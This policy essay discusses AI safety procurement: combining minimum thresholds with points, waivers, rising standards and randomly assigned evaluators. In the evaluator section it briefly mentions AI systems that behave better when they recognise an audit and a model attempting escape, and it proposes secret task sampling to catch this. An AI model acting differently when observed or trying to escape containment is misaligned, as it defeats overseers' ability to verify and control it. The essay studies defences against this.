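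Anthropic's rivals took the work. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and some users reportedly deleted ChatGPT in protest. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Developers had been moving towards military work since 2024, when several still banned it, and the money alone gave them a reason to sign. The deals therefore don't prove that Anthropic's punishment frightened any of them into dropping safeguards.

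The dispute shows that a purchasing criterion can penalise a developer's restrictions as easily as reward them. The Future of Life Institute added an indicator on military use to its July edition, and its reviewers told Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards in that area. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it considered the company's existing limits too strong. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials warned that developers can't keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

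The department has a legitimate interest in reliability, since a model that stops working during an operation could get people killed. A buyer could address that concern by testing for refusals before signing or by buying from someone else. Barring contractors from all dealings with the supplier goes much further. If Lin was right that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, the episode is better evidence about retaliation than about how suppliers respond to ordinary purchase terms.

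### When the legal duties began to apply

A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, also requires a framework and calls for measurable risk tiers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

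The law was probably one cause. In 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 companies had not yet kept their voluntary promise. The five developers that updated their frameworks in time for the deadlines are all American or American-owned. Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the index had not published one by June 2026.

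But all five had frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and they had other reasons to revise them. Google DeepMind's, for example, already covered manipulation and misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) by December 2025. The company may have been preparing for the new rules, or responding to what its models could do by then. Signatories of the EU code give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, so Mistral may have filed one even though it has none on its website.

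The new documents were weakest on the most demanding requirements. The EU code calls for measurable tiers, but the institute's reviewers told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. They also found that some of the updated frameworks lacked genuinely independent audits and did not make clear who could stop a release. The institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could enforce the rules, so developers may have done more since.

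SB 53 may even encourage weaker promises. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but it can't fine one for breaking a pledge to pause that the developer never made. Anthropic removed its pledge eight weeks after the law took effect. The fine would be trivial for a company of its size, though a public finding that it had broken its word might not be. The timing alone can't show whether the law influenced Anthropic's decision, and xAI had weakened its commitments before any such law existed.

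## Combining minimum thresholds with points

If the department in the example only scores bids, it may buy from A, which has the lowest safety score of the three. If it only sets minimums, B has no reason to exceed them. Buyers and licensing authorities can combine the two methods in four main ways.

### Points above a minimum

The simplest combination excludes every bidder below a minimum and then scores the rest. With a safety minimum of 60, A is excluded and B beats C by 78 to 73. The department also has to decide where the points start. If they start at zero, C earns most of its safety points for reaching a level that every remaining bidder had to reach. If they start at the minimum, so that 60 earns nothing and 100 earns full marks, B's safety score becomes 50 and C's becomes 12.5, and B's lead grows from 5 points to 9.5. Each extra point on the original safety scale now adds 0.5 to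 a bidder's total instead of 0.2. Starting at the minimum therefore makes safety count for more without changing the published weights, and the department should check that it intends this effect.

A minimum on the average safety score can let through a bidder with a serious weakness. Suppose B's 80 is the average of 90 for the security of its model weights, 90 for testing, 90 for incident reporting and 50 for containment. B passes if the department requires an average of 60 but fails if it requires 60 on every part. Under the second rule, C wins if it scored 65 on all four. Under the first, a bidder could score zero for containment and still pass with 80 on everything else. A minimum for each part prevents this, but each one adds a chance of excluding a compliant bidder by mistake. The department should therefore set minimums only for parts where a lapse could do serious harm.

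A conditional pass lets a bidder win now and fix minor gaps by a deadline, which is 180 days in the American defence cybersecurity programme. The department would have to list the gaps that may stay open until then and the evidence that will show the developer has closed them. It would also need a penalty it is willing to use. Its staff will depend on the model by the deadline, so a threat to end the contract may not be credible. The department could instead stop new orders and refuse updates until the developer finishes the work. Open Contracting Partnership recommends that contracts include procedures for returning to an earlier version (rollback), which would help if an update caused the gap.

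### Levels built from conditions

The fourth combination has several levels, each with its own list of conditions, and gives developers larger contracts or wider release as they move up. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contains a detailed set of such rules, although it rates 24 countries on their readiness to govern frontier AI rather than developers. Each country receives a tier from S (the highest) to D on each of 22 indicators, such as incident reporting. Assessors start with the conditions for S and work down to the first tier whose conditions the country fully meets. They don't count or weight the conditions or combine the tiers into an overall grade.

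| Tier | What a country needs for incident reporting |
|---|---|
| S | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, arrangements for sharing information and records of handling specific incidents, plus either coverage of near misses or official responses to incidents in public databases |
| A | A channel, a legal duty and records of handling specific incidents |
| B | A channel, a legal duty or sharing arrangements; or both handling records and official responses |
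| C | Handling records or official responses |
| D | None of these sets |

Six of the 24 countries reached tier S or A. A country that meets every condition except the official channel gets a B, while one with only the channel, the duty and the handling records gets an A. A system that gave one point per condition would rank the first country higher, by five points to three. The tier rule ranks it lower because the designers consider a channel essential, whatever other arrangements a country has.

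The department could use similar levels for developers. A developer with isolated test machines and a duty to report incidents might qualify to supply a model that reads code and suggests repairs. It might also need an outside audit and a tested way to shut the model down before it could supply one that changes code on live networks. A licensing authority could set similar levels for release, starting with a small group of known customers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that existing capability thresholds provide little guidance on who may obtain a model, and proposes using them to assign tiers of access.

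The country rules require records of real incidents for the higher tiers of incident reporting. Applied to AI, this would keep developers that had never had an incident out of those tiers. Records of drills would be a fairer condition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Nvidia had committed to regular drills of its emergency plans, so the idea has some precedent in the industry.

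Having several levels gives a developer that already meets the lowest minimum a reason to keep improving, but only if it can reach the next level and would benefit from doing so. Each boundary between levels also puts pressure on assessors, as the boundaries between restaurant grades did, so two or three levels are probably enough.

### Which criteria should be minimums

Lists of criteria for buying AI often leave this question open. Open Contracting Partnership's list includes security, liability and governance structures without saying which should be minimums. Five tests can help a buyer or authority decide:

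- How severe is the harm from a lapse, and can anyone reverse it?
- Do people outside the contract bear the harm?
- Can an assessor verify the practice?
- Does doing more of it keep reducing the risk?
- How quickly will the standard go out of date?

The main reason to set a minimum is the risk of severe harm to third parties. The World Internet Conference recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and Anthropic chose the four risks in its June framework partly because they are severe and difficult to reverse. A workable minimum depends on whether compliance can be verified and how quickly the standard becomes outdated. If doing more of a practice continues to help, the buyer should add points for it. The table applies these tests to six practices.

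| Practice | Severe and hard to reverse? | Do outsiders bear the harm? | Can assessors verify it? | Does more keep helping? | How fast does the standard age? | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes, against stronger attackers | Fairly fast | Minimum that rises with capability, plus points |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Yes | Mostly | That tests took place, yes; their quality, roughly | Yes, with falling returns | Fast | Minimum for testing and for bad results, plus points for thoroughness |
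| Containment of agents under test | Possibly | Almost entirely | Open routes, yes; their absence, partly | Little after the last route closes | Fast | Minimum, with a new check for each stronger model |
| Incident reporting | Indirectly | Yes, by missing a warning | Deadlines, yes; hidden incidents, rarely | Little beyond full, prompt reports | Slowly | Minimum only |
| Safety research | No single lapse does harm | They share the benefit | Roughly | Yes | Fast | Points only |
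| Governance structure | Indirectly | Partly | Posts and powers, yes; their effect, roughly | Somewhat | Slowly | Minimum for a few facts, plus points |

Weight security needs a minimum, because nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. A good minimum would require outside specialists to attempt a break-in and the developer to fix the serious flaws they found. Anthropic proposes regular tests of this kind, with security scaled to the damage a theft could do. A score for documents would be a worse basis for the minimum. On written security measures, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Amazon 74 per cent, Microsoft 49, Anthropic and OpenAI 40 each, and xAI zero. Amazon's framework spends nearly three pages on its security and names its encryption standards. A minimum of 50 per cent would exclude Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI for describing their defences in less detail,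 even if their models were no easier to steal.

It is harder to decide whether tests for dangerous capabilities should count as a minimum or earn points, because the harm is severe but the measurements are rough. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to ensure that evaluators can learn much from results about settings they did not test. A good test result is therefore weak evidence of safety. The minimum should be that qualified outsiders ran the tests with adequate access and found nothing dangerous that others could reproduce. Points can reward extra effort to draw out what a model can do. Developers' written commitments on this vary widely, with OpenAI scoring 90 per cent and five companies scoring zero.

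A minimum threshold for containment has to apply before a model is released. California's recommendations of 18 November 2026, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, including of models that are not on sale.

Incident reporting should be a minimum requirement that earns no points, because developers would have reason to hide incidents if buyers rewarded low counts, or to pad the count if buyers rewarded high ones. The requirement can still be strict. Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the government. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the California panel wants to cut the state's limit from 15 days to 48 hours. The shorter limit gives other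 developers a better chance to check for the same flaw, but a company will seldom know the cause of an incident by then. Requiring a brief notice within 48 hours and a fuller report later would warn other developers early and give the company time to investigate.

Safety research has no natural minimum, and an assessor can't easily tell whether a project will reduce risk or mainly improve the company's products. Such research can earn a bidder a modest number of points, but only if the bidder has passed all the minimum thresholds. Otherwise, a bidder could make up for an open network route by publishing papers.

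Some governance criteria suit minimum thresholds, while others suit points. Ten of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored at least 50 per cent for rules on who decides whether to develop or release a model, so a buyer could require such rules now. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Requiring one immediately would exclude most developers, so points are the better choice until the practice spreads.

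### When no bidder reaches the minimum

If the department sets the safety minimum at 85, it excludes all three bidders, including B, which scored 80. It could then waive or lower the minimum, buy a model for restricted use, or buy nothing.

The worst response would be to waive the minimum for everyone and return to the original scores. A would then win by 79 to 78, and the department would buy from the least safe bidder despite its strict safety rule. If the department must grant a waiver, it should consider only B, which came closest to the minimum, and require B to close the gap by a fixed date. It should also publish the reasons and the name of the official who approved the waiver. Otherwise waivers can become routine, especially if the department depends on one company.

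Buying nothing leaves flaws in the department's networks, but a short delay may be worthwhile. Suppose B could gain the missing five points by spending £2.5 million, and the contract would earn it £4 million. B will spend the money if it believes the department will hold to the minimum and run the tender again, but not if it expects a waiver. Frequent waivers therefore make developers less likely to reach the minimum next time. If no developer could reach 85 however much it spent, though, waiting would achieve nothing.

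Restricting use helps when the model or its safeguards fall short. The department could run the model on an isolated copy of its network and have staff approve each repair. These restrictions would not improve containment at the developer's laboratory, where test models could still reach strangers' computers. To address that risk, the department would need to restrict the developer, for example by requiring it to halt its riskiest tests until it fixes the containment.

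Whether to lower the minimum depends on why the department chose 85. If engineers had shown that developers scoring below 85 usually leave open routes to the internet, the lack of a qualified bidder doesn't make 80 safe. If officials chose 85 because it sounded demanding, they should correct it in a new tender. Changing it after the bids arrive would let them favour a particular company, and other developers may have stayed away because of the published minimum. Asking developers for evidence before the tender would make such a mistake less likely.

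### Raising the minimum

Suppose the department expects to buy models every year and announces minimums of 60 for 2027, 70 for 2028 and 80 for 2029. Developers can plan their spending, and C knows that its score of 65 will be too low in 2028. A fixed schedule has to specify a standard as well as a date. According to CNA, signatories of the White House accord agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, but a company could meet that deadline with a weak standard.

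A schedule can also fall behind the technology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* ties its proposed threshold for automated AI research to the observed rate of AI progress, so the trigger depends on a measurement instead of a date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that any legal threshold for requiring audits be open to change. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year.

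Another approach is to raise the minimum to what leading developers have shown to be feasible. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call that measure impractical. Taking the best score on each criterion gives 75 per cent for governance, 54 for treating risks, 47 for identifying them and 39 for analysing them, or 54 overall. These figures combine different companies' practices, and no company has shown that it can do everything at once. Requiring 54 per cent overall immediately would exclude all twelve companies, since the best scored 34. An authority could instead require the proven practices one at a time, starting with those that do most to protect outsiders.

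Leading developers may hide new safety practices if the authority makes them compulsory too soon. Suppose a new containment method costs a developer £3 million and earns it an extra £2 million a year while it brings points that rivals lack. If the authority makes the method compulsory after one year, the developer loses £1 million and would have done better not to develop the method, or to use it quietly. If the authority waits two years, the developer gains £1 million. The authority can therefore encourage developers to reveal new practices by promising that each will earn points for a set period before it becomes a minimum. For a practice that prevents severe harm, the authority could shorten the wait and pay part of the cost.

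Leading developers won't always want to hide their best practices. A rich developer may welcome a minimum that its smaller rivals can't afford, and may even exaggerate how easily they could meet it. Setting the minimum by the second-best score on each criterion, instead of the best, reduces the incentive to hide or exaggerate because no company can raise the minimum alone. But it also slows progress. On the criterion of having an executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75 per cent and the next-best companies 25, so the minimum would stay low until another company followed Anthropic.

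Leading developers can also weaken their practices together, as they did with their pledges to pause. If an authority recalculated its minimum from current practice every year, the minimum would then fall too. The authority should keep the old level unless it publishes evidence that a lower one is safe.

### Rating evaluators and assigning them at random

All these designs depend on the evaluator's honesty, and a developer near a minimum threshold has a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic calls this *evaluator shopping* and proposes that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

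Suppose one of five evaluators is lenient. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick the lenient one every time, but a lottery would assign it only one time in five. The lottery also gives the other four less reason to become lenient, since doing so wouldn't win them more work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters.

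The best evidence for this kind of reform comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 plants. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated a random sample of the readings, with a 20 per cent chance of a visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

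Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Plants in the reformed group then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully in the reformed group, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors. This suggests that an evaluator's rating matters less than the conditions it works under, since the same evaluator may be strict under one arrangement and lenient under another.

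Gujarat already had rules that resemble current proposals for AI evaluators, but those rules had not been enough. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that AI companies not own their evaluators, give them other significant business, or tie their pay to the findings. These conditions are sensible, but they would still let a company choose its evaluator. The California panel went further and recommended that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them itself. But Duflo and colleagues tested their reforms as a package, so random assignment alone might have achieved much less.

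The lottery would also work less well with few evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessment organisations are small, and that some of their staff may hold shares in AI companies where they used to work. Excluding evaluators with such conflicts shrinks the pool further. Evaluators also specialise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has engaged Apollo Research to look for covert misbehaviour, METR to assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire to analyse models during training. An authority could hardly swap them at random, so it would need several evaluators in each specialism. If there were only two and one was lenient, the developer would have an even chance of getting the lenient one.

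Ratings based on the rigour of public reasoning, as Anthropic suggests, would favour evaluators who write well. Repeating a sample of their work, as in Gujarat, would be a better check on accuracy. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a version of this check for AI systems that behave better when they recognise an audit. Before a system goes into use, the auditor secretly picks a random sample of its future tasks and publishes a coded record of the choice that nobody can alter. The system can't tell which tasks count, and the results can also be used to score the evaluator. This would work for common failures but not for very rare ones. If a model attempted to escape once in a million tasks, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 99 per cent chance of missing every attempt.

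Whoever rates the evaluators must also be independent. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI, would be an obvious candidate, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff now informally answer to a White House office. An administration that wanted to help or punish a developer could rate compliant evaluators highly and leave the rest out of the lottery. Published criteria, an appeal against low ratings and a public draw would make that harder.

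Random assignment need not cover all outside work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and a developer should be free to choose the people who help it find faults. The authority should assign the evaluators who decide whether a developer has met a minimum, pay them from a common fund, and keep them from advising that developer.
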